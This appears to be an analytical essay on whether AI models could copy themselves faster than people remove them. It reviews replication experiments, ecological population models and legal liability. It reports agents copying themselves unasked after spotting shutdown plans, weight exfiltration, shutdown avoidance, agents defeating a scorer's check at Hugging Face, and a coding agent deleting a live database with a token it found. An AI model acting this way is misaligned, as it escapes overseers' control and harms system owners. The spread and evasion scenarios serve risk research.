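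So the test completed a full cycle of copying only in a loose sense. It did not meet Palisade's condition, because the copies depended on a model that had not been copied. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the separate server and say the missing logins make their result an upper bound on success with real devices. Kurtzer is right that their title goes beyond what they demonstrated, although the phrase "may be capable" is a hedge. His complaint that the experiment showed no agency matters less, because Morris's worm had no agency either.

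The warning depends more on a forecast than on the eight devices. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate. Matching the result would only mean success in the same simplified test. Someone would still have to show that a small model could get into real devices, some of which have passwords, and work well enough at a fraction of a token per second.

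In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes putting a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his lights and giving it a list of three devices. The model followed his rules, and then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. It is far smaller than the models Anthropic is worried about, but the anecdote suggests that running a model on cheap hardware is easier than getting useful work out of it.

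### Whether models copy themselves unasked

In all the main experiments, people told the models to make copies. Critics are right to stress this, because headlines about self-replicating AI tend to suggest that a machine wanted to escape. The tests provide evidence of self-propagation but hardly any evidence of self-direction. The table therefore groups these AI systems with the three worms, although the AI systems choose more of the details themselves.

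Pan and colleagues also tested whether agents could copy themselves unasked. They gave agents an unrelated task and let them discover signs that people intended to shut them down. In some trials, an agent then copied itself to another device without being told to. This result belongs in the bottom right cell, for agents that spread copies of themselves unasked, but we can't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use from a few successes in a scenario built to test for it.

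Palisade's paper summarises other experiments of this kind. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves when under pressure to keep a computing service running. This may be less sinister than it sounds, since starting more copies of a program is a normal way to handle more work. In another, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of its developer's control in 35 to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the figure was 0.5%.

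AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, according to Palisade, even though the models' measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Most likely, current models rarely try to copy themselves unless someone tells them to or puts them in a situation where it seems useful. This is reassuring about the risk of a model escaping on its own initiative, but less so about the risk of someone releasing a self-copying model, as people have released worms for almost forty years.

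Refusals don't reliably prevent that either. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of Palisade's initial runs, none of the runs against the next target, and 78% of the runs against the one after that. Its refusals seem to have depended heavily on how Palisade worded the task. Anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

### Defenders and the open internet

None of these studies shows an AI model persisting while people try to remove it. RepliBench found in 2025 that keeping access to new machines was among the models' weakest skills. Pan and colleagues report that some agents avoided being shut down when told to do so, but this was in a test environment with no security team opposing them. Palisade's targets had no defenders, and the worm in Toronto did not try to hide.

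Palisade argues that defenders may be too slow, because each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes in its tests, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since many intruders work hard to avoid notice and an agent moving 119 gigabytes might be more conspicuous, though companies that work with AI regularly move files of that size. Nobody has measured outside a laboratory the several rates that determine whether copies could outpace removal.

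There is no confirmed case of an AI model multiplying in the wild either. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, but OpenAI had started them all on its own computers, so they were not copies that the agents had made of themselves. Zhou and Freeman, whom Saxton quotes, wrote in October 2026 that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their statement is more convincing because they were arguing that one may arrive soon.

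The lack of known cases is better evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one. Morris's worm was obvious because it crashed the machines it reached. A model running slowly on neglected television boxes, its copies doubling every few days, might go unnoticed for weeks.

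## When a population of AI copies could sustain itself

Whether an outbreak of AI copies would last depends on how fast new copies appear and how fast existing ones disappear. If premise 3 is right, a population of copies should die out once nobody is helping it spread. Crawley and Tanaka used equations from ecology in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) to work out when such a population would keep growing instead.

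They count only active AI systems that can help to add more. A controller that directs several subagents counts as one system. The members of a population might run extra agents on stolen access keys, install an open-weight model on hacked computers, copy their own weights to an outside server, or recruit agents that are already running. Recruitment happened before the break-in at Hugging Face, when one agent's request for help led to a group of about 1,200. (That group could not have grown forever, because all its members came from the agents OpenAI had started.)

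### Copies that act alone

Suppose there are N copies, and each makes one attempt a day to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ (kappa) copies on average. Each day a fraction μ (mu) of the existing copies disappears, because somebody finds them, their money runs out or their machines fail. Then

change per day = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ ÷ κ. This is the same condition as a reproduction number above 1. A copy that has a probability μ of disappearing each day lasts 1 ÷ μ days on average, and it adds κq copies on each of them, so

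R = κq ÷ μ

If κ is 2 and μ is 0.4, a copy lasts two and a half days on average, and the population grows only if more than one attempt in five succeeds:

| Success rate q | Copies added per 100 each day | Copies lost per 100 each day | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |

If someone released 100 copies at a success rate of 0.1, there would be about 200 copies in total, by the formula 1 ÷ (1 − R), before the outbreak died out, so premise 3 would hold. At 0.3, the same 100 copies would grow to about 620 after ten days without further help, and premise 3 would no longer be true.

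Nobody has measured κ or μ for AI copies outside a laboratory, but a population could sustain itself even if very few copying attempts succeeded. Each copy in Palisade's tests took up to an hour to make, and companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, so the population would grow if more than about one in 240 produced a new copy. Palisade's best open-weight model succeeded in a third of its runs, but most real attempts might fail because the model couldn't find a vulnerable machine with a suitable GPU.

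### Copies that work together

When copies act alone, the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows. A population with an R of 0.5 will shrink whether it has ten copies or ten thousand. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they discovered, and Crawley and Tanaka examined what happens if larger groups are also more capable.

They treat breaking into new computers as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so a search that goes slightly deeper takes much more work. They assume that N copies can do N times as much useful work as one, and that each extra step of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise have failed. If a group of N₀ copies succeeds with probability p₀, these assumptions give a group of N copies the success probability

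p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

The number β (beta) is the collaboration gain. Every doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β), so extra copies help more when β is larger.

In their main example, 16 copies working together succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a success rate of 20% to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Each doubling then reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. It falls from 90% with 16 copies to 81.7% with 256 and 79.7% with 512, so it crosses the required 80% somewhere between the last two. The exact threshold is

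16 × (0.90 ÷ 0.80)^(1 ÷ 0.035) ≈ 463 copies

This is an Allee threshold. A population of 100 would tend to shrink and one of 1,000 would tend to grow, even though the individual copies are equally capable. As with animals, one release of 1,000 copies would be more dangerous than ten separate releases of 100. If a laboratory tested 16 copies, saw them dwindle and concluded that the model was safe, it could be wrong about a larger group. OpenAI has published results on hacking tasks for groups of up to 16 agents, but it ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled settings, and measure how their abilities change.

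### How much the threshold can move

The threshold of 463 is illustrative, and small changes to the inputs change it a lot. If the collaboration gain is 0.07 instead of 0.035, the threshold falls to about 86. If 16 copies succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%, it falls to about 90.

Nobody has measured the collaboration gain for the task of adding copies. The closest evidence comes from SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write working attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI reported results for groups of one, four and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to those results. The gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threshold would range from about 1,780 copies down to 88. Even this range is uncertain, because each curve was fitted to only three points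 and many other curves would pass near them.

The threshold also depends on how well large groups cooperate. If copies duplicate some of each other's work, it could rise to 1,714. If they all have to communicate through one channel that eventually fills up, the threshold is about 550 in one version of the calculation. In another version, coordination takes so much effort that very large groups get less done than medium-sized ones, and the population grows only while it has between 761 and 2,610 copies.

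A less obvious assumption is that each successful break-in adds copies in proportion to the population, as if one stolen password let every copy install two more. That might be true if the break-in used a flaw in software that runs on millions of computers. But suppose each success opened a single data centre with room for 100 copies, however many had taken part. With the same losses of 40% a day, the population would settle at about 30 and have no threshold to cross.

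The calculation also tracks the average population, which can be misleading when all the copies share one attempt a day. With κ at 2 and μ at 0.4, a population of 463 falls to about 278 if the attempt fails and rises to about 1,204 if it succeeds. Five typical days would include one success and four failures, leaving about 156 copies. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations become very large, much as a few patients caused most SARS infections. If daily gains and losses were a few per cent, luck would matter much less and 463 would be a better guide.

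Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not claim to make precise predictions. They write that it "does not establish whether current agent populations are already near" a threshold. It is mainly useful for identifying what someone would have to measure to find out.

### From release to harm

An AI model would have to pass through much the same stages as an introduced species. For a closed model, the first barrier is the developer's control of the weights, which is like an animal's captivity. Open-weight models have already passed it. The largest models would be difficult to steal and keep because they have to run in data centres. Nolan mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them. Instead of stealing weights, agents could use somebody else's access keys, but the developer could cut them off by cancelling the keys.

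An open-weight model may not need to transfer its own weights to copy itself to another machine. In some of the successful runs in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent worked out that the weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there, although nobody had suggested it. This somewhat weakens Jeff Watkins's objection, in Live Science, that moving a large model around a company's network would look suspicious. The download would be just as large, but many companies download AI models from Hugging Face for ordinary reasons.

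To become established, the copies need a continuing supply of hardware, which they could steal or pay for. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. He describes a system that arranges to run on an outside cloud provider's machines, where its developer can't switch it off. In his scenario, the system either pays its own bills or runs without the knowledge of the people paying them.

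*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) discusses how an agent might earn enough to cover its computing, storage and transaction fees, for example by doing online work or trading cryptocurrency. Once it could reproduce, losing any single copy would matter less, because the lineage could continue through the others.

A copy can survive by covering its own costs, but a population can grow only if its copies also earn enough to set up new ones. Suppose a copy pays $1,500 a month for its server and earns $1,600, and setting up another copy costs $1,000. The first copy needs ten months to save for one successor. If copies last five months on average before somebody shuts them down, R, the average number of successors per copy, is about 0.5, and the population dies out even though every copy is profitable. Copies on hijacked machines would have no rent to pay, but the owners might discover them sooner.

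Software may not need much intelligence to reproduce by buying servers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of file-sharing servers that a person starts with a single server. The software is then meant to get more servers on the commercial market, guided only by economic settings that each new server inherits. Its developers ran it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers, and had not yet launched it at full scale. Real customers, prices and fraud checks could make replication much harder than it was on the replicas.

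An established population also has to survive in new surroundings to spread. Zhou and Freeman think AI could have an advantage over ordinary malicious software because it could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. The trade-off is that it would spread more slowly, and an outbreak that doubled only every few days could have a quiet period like the lag phase of an invasive plant. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that such a network might later break into data centres to grow faster, though Anthropic's experiments did not show this.

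People can also use AI to build malware that spreads without carrying an AI model. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, mentions a worm that researchers at Calif built with AI's help. It could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without the contacts clicking on anything. Such a worm needs no GPUs, so it could probably spread much faster than a large AI model, but it could not adapt to an unfamiliar defence.

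How much harm the copies did would depend on what they used the machines for. Zhou and Freeman ran one copy on 15 television boxes, which together generated 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a million boxes could run about 67,000 copies and generate about 26,000 tokens a second in total. Each copy would be very slow at anything complicated, but together they could produce about 7.5 million 300-token scam messages a day. They could also flood websites with traffic, as botnets (networks of hijacked devices) already do without AI.

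A small population of AI copies in widely used systems could do more damage than a large one on neglected devices. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024 a security company's faulty update, which was not an attack and did not copy itself, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

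### Where the comparison with living things may fail

Unlike knotweed, an AI copy depends on people, who maintain the electricity, network and computer it needs. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, made a similar point to Sabin. An ordinary botnet costs its operators very little to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, which Lee calls "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company behind it can watch the agents and cut them off. If it uses an open-weight model, the attackers have to pay for the computing.

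City rats and bed bugs also depend on people. They persist because people cannot withdraw their support without giving up something they need themselves, such as stored food or a bed. The budgerigars on Tresco were more vulnerable because people could have stopped feeding them.

An AI agent that depends on one company's servers would be more like the budgerigars, because it can last only as long as the company allows. Copies spread across thousands of hijacked machines would be more like the bed bugs. They would be harder to cut off from computing power, because nobody will switch off the internet to get rid of them. Lee's point about cost depends on the attackers paying for their computing, but criminals already mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. Crawley and Tanaka treat this as a precedent for AI agents that steal computing power. The best hardware may be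 the hardest to keep, though, because the owners of expensive GPUs have good reason to check what their machines are doing.

People can also fight an outbreak by patching software and disconnecting machines. These measures closely resemble vaccination and quarantine, and the mathematics of vaccination carries over fairly well. If a patch fully protects a machine, an outbreak shrinks once the share of patched machines exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ R, which is a third at an R of 1.5 and three-quarters at an R of 4. A company can send a patch to millions of devices within days, far faster than doctors could vaccinate as many people, though some cheap devices never receive one.

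If an AI worm can often find another way in, though, a repair works like a vaccine that protects only some of the time. If the repair halved the chance of a break-in, repairing every machine would reduce an R of 1.5 to 0.75 and end the outbreak. It would reduce an R of 4 only to 2, so the worm would keep spreading. The headline of Page's article on AI worms, *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026), is too pessimistic for the first case, because a repair can end an outbreak without stopping every attack.

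Finding and removing copies faster can also be very effective. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, if κ is 2 and defenders increase the daily losses from 40% to 60%, the required success rate rises from 20% to 30% and the threshold from 463 copies to about 21,000. They assume that the share of copies lost stays the same as the population grows, but it could rise if larger outbreaks attract more attention, as Morris's worm did, or fall if the copies get better at hiding as the group grows.

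Biology is a much weaker guide to how AI copies might plan. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, but only through chance mutations, some of which happen to spread better. A rat may learn to avoid a poisoned bait after surviving it, but AI copies might read about the defences against them in advance, choose poorly guarded machines and avoid attention until there were enough of them for the population to grow. A biologist can estimate a germ's R from past outbreaks by assuming the next one will be broadly similar. That assumption would be much weaker for AI copies that had notes on why earlier attempts failed.

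Planning doesn't always help, though. The agents at Hugging Face spent much of their effort getting around a check that did not exist, so defenders might be able to mislead AI copies in ways that would have no effect on a virus. Copies of the same AI model may also share weaknesses, so one well-designed trap might catch most of them, much as a single disease destroyed Ireland's potato crop in the 1840s, when much of it was nearly identical genetically. But copies with different notes and histories can behave differently, and a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join an attack that hundreds of others joined.

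### METR's threat model and the views of 2026

In 2024, METR, which later helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, set out a threat model for what it called rogue replication. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Both abilities affect R, because agents that are better at acquiring resources have a higher q or κ, and those that are better at evading shutdown have a lower μ.

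Meanwhile, AI companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger a stricter level of safeguards. A 2024 revision made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level. OpenAI moved it to a research category, and it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. Over the same period, AI models became much better at copying themselves. A company could reasonably prefer to track the abilities that replication depends on, such as hacking, but testing each ability separately would not show whether a large group of copies could sustain itself.

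In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, said this would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between the concept and reality.

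Amodei's main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which is good evidence that agents can break into real systems and cooperate, but weaker evidence about how long they could survive. OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety filters for the test, and Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the security around them was "extremely lax". The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so they never had to find their own hardware.

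Dhamani and Notch have the stronger argument about the entire internet. But Premise 3 would fail with a much smaller outbreak, such as one in which a few thousand copies on neglected devices replicated slightly faster than people removed them. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous".

Most experiments so far concern METR's condition about acquiring resources. To test the other condition, researchers could release copies in an isolated network, let a professional security team hunt them, and record how long each copy lasted and how many others it made before being removed. They would need to repeat the test with different numbers of copies, because a security team that easily removed 16 might not keep up with 1,000.

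## Whether human responsibility makes every AI harm a human-driven one

Premise 2, that a person causes every AI harm, can seem too obvious to dispute. People designed the tests that led to the incidents of 2026, and misconfigured some of those tests. If copies of an AI model ever multiplied faster than people could remove them, people would still have built the model and started the first copy.

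The premise treats three separate questions as one: who started the chain of events, who did wrong or should be held liable, and what keeps the harm going. The amplifier argument requires that people keep the harm going, since only then will it stop when they stop.

### Origin, blame and persistence

Suppose two criminals want to rob strangers online. One writes scam messages with a chatbot, and the other releases a worm that steals passwords from every computer it reaches. Both started the harm and intended it, and a court might give them the same sentence. When the police arrest them, the scam ends, but the worm keeps stealing passwords. Origin and blame are the same in both cases, so they can't explain why only the worm's harm continues after the arrests.

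We can also understand why a harm persists without knowing much about its origin or who is to blame. Nobody knows who released the 1977 influenza virus, but it clearly persisted because infected people infected others.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that people keep harm going by neglecting to stop it. OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face by switching off its agents, and its failure to notice the attack may well be serious. But neglect differs from the effort in premise 3. Harm from an amplifier falls when the people behind it do less, while harm that continues through neglect falls when people do more, because somebody has to notice it and intervene. If failing to stop harm counted as driving it, any flood that people could have prevented with a higher wall would be human-driven.

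### The reservoir and the tiger

Judges have long dealt with things that escape their owners' control. In 1860 John Rylands commissioned a reservoir to supply his mill. The site had old mine shafts beneath it, blocked with soil. When the reservoir filled, one shaft burst, and water ran through disused workings and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The courts found that Rylands had not been negligent but made him pay anyway. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords affirmed in 1868, the judge Colin Blackburn held that people who keep on their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" do so at their own peril.

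In *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell (The Bahamas)*, Lord Leggatt (2026) explains that this rule depends on risk, not fault. People may keep a dangerous thing, but if it escapes they pay for the damage, however careful they were. He was giving the decision of the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from several other countries, in a case about a leak of about 24,000 gallons of petrol from a filling station in Nassau. Rubis had leased the station to another firm, but the judges held that Rubis would be liable for any damage to a neighbour's property because it had required its tenant to store Rubis fuel there and had kept a high degree of control over the tanks. They sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the petrol had reached the neighbour's property.

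The same liability rule can cover things that behave very differently once they escape. Water stops flowing when the reservoir is empty. Petrol can stay in the ground for many years, as an expert witness in the Rubis case pointed out, but it doesn't produce more petrol. A tiger keeps hunting. Leggatt quotes an earlier judge who saw no difference in principle between letting a man-eating tiger escape from your land and letting it escape from the back of your wagon. The keeper's liability therefore doesn't show whether more people are likely to be harmed.

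*A different breed* (Harris, 2008) explains that England's Animals Act 1971 divides animals into those that belong to a dangerous species and those that do not. If a tiger mauls somebody, its keeper is liable without any proof of fault. The keeper of an ordinary dog is strictly liable only under further conditions, one of which is that the damage was of a kind the dog was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe. The law can hold keepers liable without treating the animal's act as their own. The strict rule is useful because tigers act by themselves. If they attacked only on command, the ordinary law of assault would deal with most cases.

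Several legal scholars want to treat AI agents in a similar way. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares deploying an agent to releasing a wild animal, and suggests adapting the Animals Act so that users who know of the danger and lose control of an agent are responsible for what it does. But it notes that a user, unlike a tiger's keeper, can hardly know an agent is dangerous if it misbehaves only rarely and at random. The legal scholar Anat Lior also uses the example of an escaped tiger and favours strict liability, but admits in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that this approach is currently unpopular. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls the demand for strict liability across the board a siren song.

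Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, compares AI agents to dogs and their wild relatives in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). He rates agents by how dangerous and how domesticated they are. A customer-service chatbot that offers a discount by mistake is a Pomeranian, because it does little harm and has an obvious owner to sue. An agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner is a wolf.

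Weinstock's scale of domesticity covers both whether someone is responsible for an agent and how far anyone can control it. A pet dog usually has an owner who does both, but an agent can have one without the other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an obvious owner, but nobody was controlling them. They are closer to Weinstock's stray dogs, a comparison he uses for agents that people started and forgot, which keep running after their task is over. A stray's collar may show who should pay for the damage, but it doesn't give anyone control of the dog.

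### Intervening causes

People are not legally liable for everything that follows from what they did. An intervening cause is an event that comes between someone's conduct and the harm, and is important enough to relieve that person of liability. In *Rickards v Lothian*, an Australian case that reached the Privy Council in 1913, a stranger maliciously blocked the waste pipe of a top-floor basin and left the tap running. The water damaged a dealer's books two floors below. The defendant, who leased the building, was not liable because the stranger had caused the flood.

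If an AI agent's decision counted in the same way as the stranger's, developers could escape liability whenever an agent did something nobody had told it to do. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, says many scholars hold a related view, that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary ideas about causation and that existing law is inadequate. Herbosch calls this "technological exceptionalism".

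The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, is more confident in existing law. It published a non-binding statement on July 7, 2026, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks that when a criminal misuses an AI system, the developer is in much the same position as the maker of a knife used in a stabbing. The criminal's own decision will probably break the chain of causation, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. But when an AI system acts autonomously, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer or the business using it would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

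Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the taskforce also compared autonomous AI to a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain of causation, even if the act was deliberate. For example, an adult who gives a small boy a loaded air gun may have to compensate a neighbour whose eye the boy injures, even though the boy chose to fire.

On the taskforce's account, a developer is more likely to be liable when the AI acts by itself than when a criminal drives the harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* describes the general pattern that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. This is awkward for anyone who infers persistence from blame. If a court ordered OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face, that would not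 be evidence that people had driven the attack.

Whether an English court would make such an order is less certain. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) treats both companies as English for the sake of argument. It argues that an escaped agent certainly fits Blackburn's description of something likely to do mischief, but that judges are unlikely to create a new strict liability for AI because victims could bring most such claims in negligence. OpenAI might respond that it could not reasonably have known about the software flaw its agents used to get online, or foreseen what they would do. That defence will be harder to use after July 2026, and it may already have been weak, since one of OpenAI's agents had tried to break through an internal service during training in May.

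*Rylands v Fletcher* itself may not cover what the agents did. Leggatt describes the rule as covering physical damage from a tangible thing that escapes from land. The agents sent commands over the internet and never left OpenAI's computers, so nothing literally escaped. A new European Union directive on defective products covers software that goes on the market after December 9, 2026, and requires companies to disclose relevant evidence to claimants. But it protects only consumers, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

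### Giving companies an excuse

The best reason to insist that people are behind every AI harm is practical. If journalists, regulators and courts get used to treating an AI system as the one that acted, the company that built or deployed it may avoid paying for the damage.

Companies have tried to shift responsibility onto their AI systems. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount after booking. The airline refused to honour it and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

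In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) is worried about larger cases. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Saying that the agent went rogue does not explain how it was able to do this. Someone had created a token that could delete a database, and someone else had left it where an agent could find it.

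The law gives this worry some support. An employer is usually liable for an employee's wrongs at work, under a rule called vicarious liability. But an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a legal wrong for which the company using it would be liable. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a company can therefore profit from an autonomous system while the system's autonomy shields the company from this kind of liability. If no other law applied, a company could reduce its legal exposure by replacing a supervised clerk with an unsupervised AI agent, which would be a bad incentive.

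California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that created the law, acknowledges that no defendant had yet succeeded with this argument. Business groups opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting evidence about what had caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, but the final text allows such evidence.

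The ban does not depend on whether an AI system ever acts autonomously. A court can refuse to hear the excuse even when the facts behind it are true, just as it can make a tiger's keeper pay even though the tiger acted by itself. It can therefore accept an accurate description of what an agent did and still make the company pay. The description may even strengthen the case against the company, because a company that knows what its agent has done has reason to expect it again, like an owner who knows their dog has bitten someone.

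Denying that agents act by themselves can also shift blame, in this case from the developer to the user. If every AI harm were human-driven, a developer could attribute each one to the user's misuse, as a knife-maker blames the criminal. The Australian man whose assistant hacked a system to get him into a fitness class would count as a hacker, and the company that made the assistant would only have sold him a tool.

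Some of the worry remains, because both the British statement and the Californian law leave room for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. An agent that finds new ways of causing harm makes that argument easier, and nothing stops the public from accepting it either. These are good reasons to ask who gave an agent its access and who was supposed to be watching it, though they don't show that the agent will stop when those people do.

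### When people and AI plan together

Another objection is that there may be no clear answer to whether the person or the AI is the agent. Great ability, a capacity for planning, and an understanding of how to gain power do not all have to be in one system, although many accounts of catastrophic AI combine them in one.

Suppose an intelligence service has an AI that is better than any person at hacking and persuasion but never sets its own goals. Officers choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and work out what to do when a rival notices. The AI carries out each step. Together, they might seize control of a country, or eventually of much more. The planning would come from the people and the AI together, and the result could be as bad as if the AI had schemed alone.

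This is right about the danger. Such a partnership could be catastrophic, and it could come sooner than an AI that plans well by itself, because people already know how to plan. It is also right that credit for a plan can be impossible to divide. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, Claude worked out most of the tactics, while the spies picked the targets and approved the break-ins, so there may be no single correct answer to who planned a particular break-in.

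Courts may still sometimes have to divide responsibility for a harm between a person and an AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that they assign liability by reconstructing how much authority over planning each had. The paper acknowledges that this works best where good records of their interaction exist, and that strict liability serves victims better where such records are missing.

The stopping test is whether new harm ends when people stop working towards it, and it doesn't require dividing credit for the harm between people and the AI. If the officers of the imaginary intelligence service resigned, their AI would finish its current step and then have nothing to do. It would be an amplifier, like Claude in the espionage campaign, even if it were powerful enough to end a civilisation. At Hugging Face, nobody was working towards the break-in, so there was no such effort to withdraw.

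Even a weapon that people planned in every detail can fail the test. Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. It had no judgement, and its makers supplied all the strategy. But it was a worm, and it also spread to many computers that had nothing to do with Iran's nuclear programme.

Partnerships can also change. If the officers got into the habit of approving every step without reading it, their AI would still be an amplifier, because it would still wait for them. But if somebody then changed a setting so that the AI went ahead after ten minutes without a reply, and chose its own next target, the harm could continue after everyone went home. That change would be easy to describe, even though a court might find it hard to say when the AI had taken over the planning. The new setting would also remove a limit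 on scale, since officers can direct only so many agents at once.

The test is harder to apply when an AI system keeps people working for it. An agent might hire people for errands that looked innocent and replace anyone who left. The harm would depend on their work, but it would still count as autonomous because they would not be trying to cause it.

However, if the agent persuaded people that its aims were worth pursuing, they would work towards the harm willingly. The agent might recruit replacements whenever some gave up, and the people might restart the agent whenever somebody switched it off. Removing either the agent or the people would not reliably end the harm, and there might be no fact about which was keeping it going.

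## How precautions differ for the two kinds of hazard

Premise 4 is that managing human-driven risks is enough. If so, the precautions people already take against criminals and careless firms should also protect them from an AI system that nobody is directing. Some precautions do, but others stop working when no person is trying to cause the harm.

An amplifier does k × E of harm a week, so people can reduce either the harm done per hour of effort or the number of hours. For AI copies that act alone, R is κq ÷ μ, so defenders have to make fewer copying attempts succeed, limit how many copies each success adds, or remove existing copies sooner, and arresting whoever released the first copy does none of these.

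### Precautions that act on people

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives three reasons why malicious users might be unable to do severe harm with a model. The model may reliably refuse to help, monitors may catch people who get help anyway, or the company may give access only to people it trusts. An October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside its log of policy changes, combines similar measures and adds a rapid response to new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

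These precautions can be useful even if they are imperfect. If filters and bans stop nine-tenths of the frauds that depend on AI, the harm from those frauds falls by about nine-tenths, unless the fraudsters try more often. OpenAI wants its monitors to stop malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm", so it accepts that some harm may come first. That is reasonable for an amplifier, because the harm stops growing when the user loses access.

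Deterrence works by changing what people expect to gain. Suppose a fraudster could make $50,000 and has a 10% chance of a punishment as bad as losing $400,000. The expected punishment is $40,000, so the fraud pays. If the police double the chance of punishment, the expected punishment rises to $80,000 and the fraud no longer pays.

When no person wants the harm, nobody weighs its benefits against the risk of prison. OpenAI's staff could not do so because they did not know their models were attacking Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Contacting the FBI was a sensible response to a break-in, but it could have stopped this one only if it led somebody to the agents.

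Many of the agents believed that the scorer would check their methods, but this did not deter them, and they tried to defeat the check. Penalties during training can change how a model behaves later, but they don't help with one that is already loose. Fines and lawsuits can also make companies more careful before they run a model. Robert Tappan Morris's conviction may have discouraged other students from releasing worms, but it did not remove any copies of his.

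### Precautions that act on the system

When an AI system could amplify human harm, evaluators have to find out how much more harm people could do with it, which uplift trials measure. When a system could cause harm on its own, they also have to find out what it does without being asked and whether its copies could multiply faster than people could remove them.

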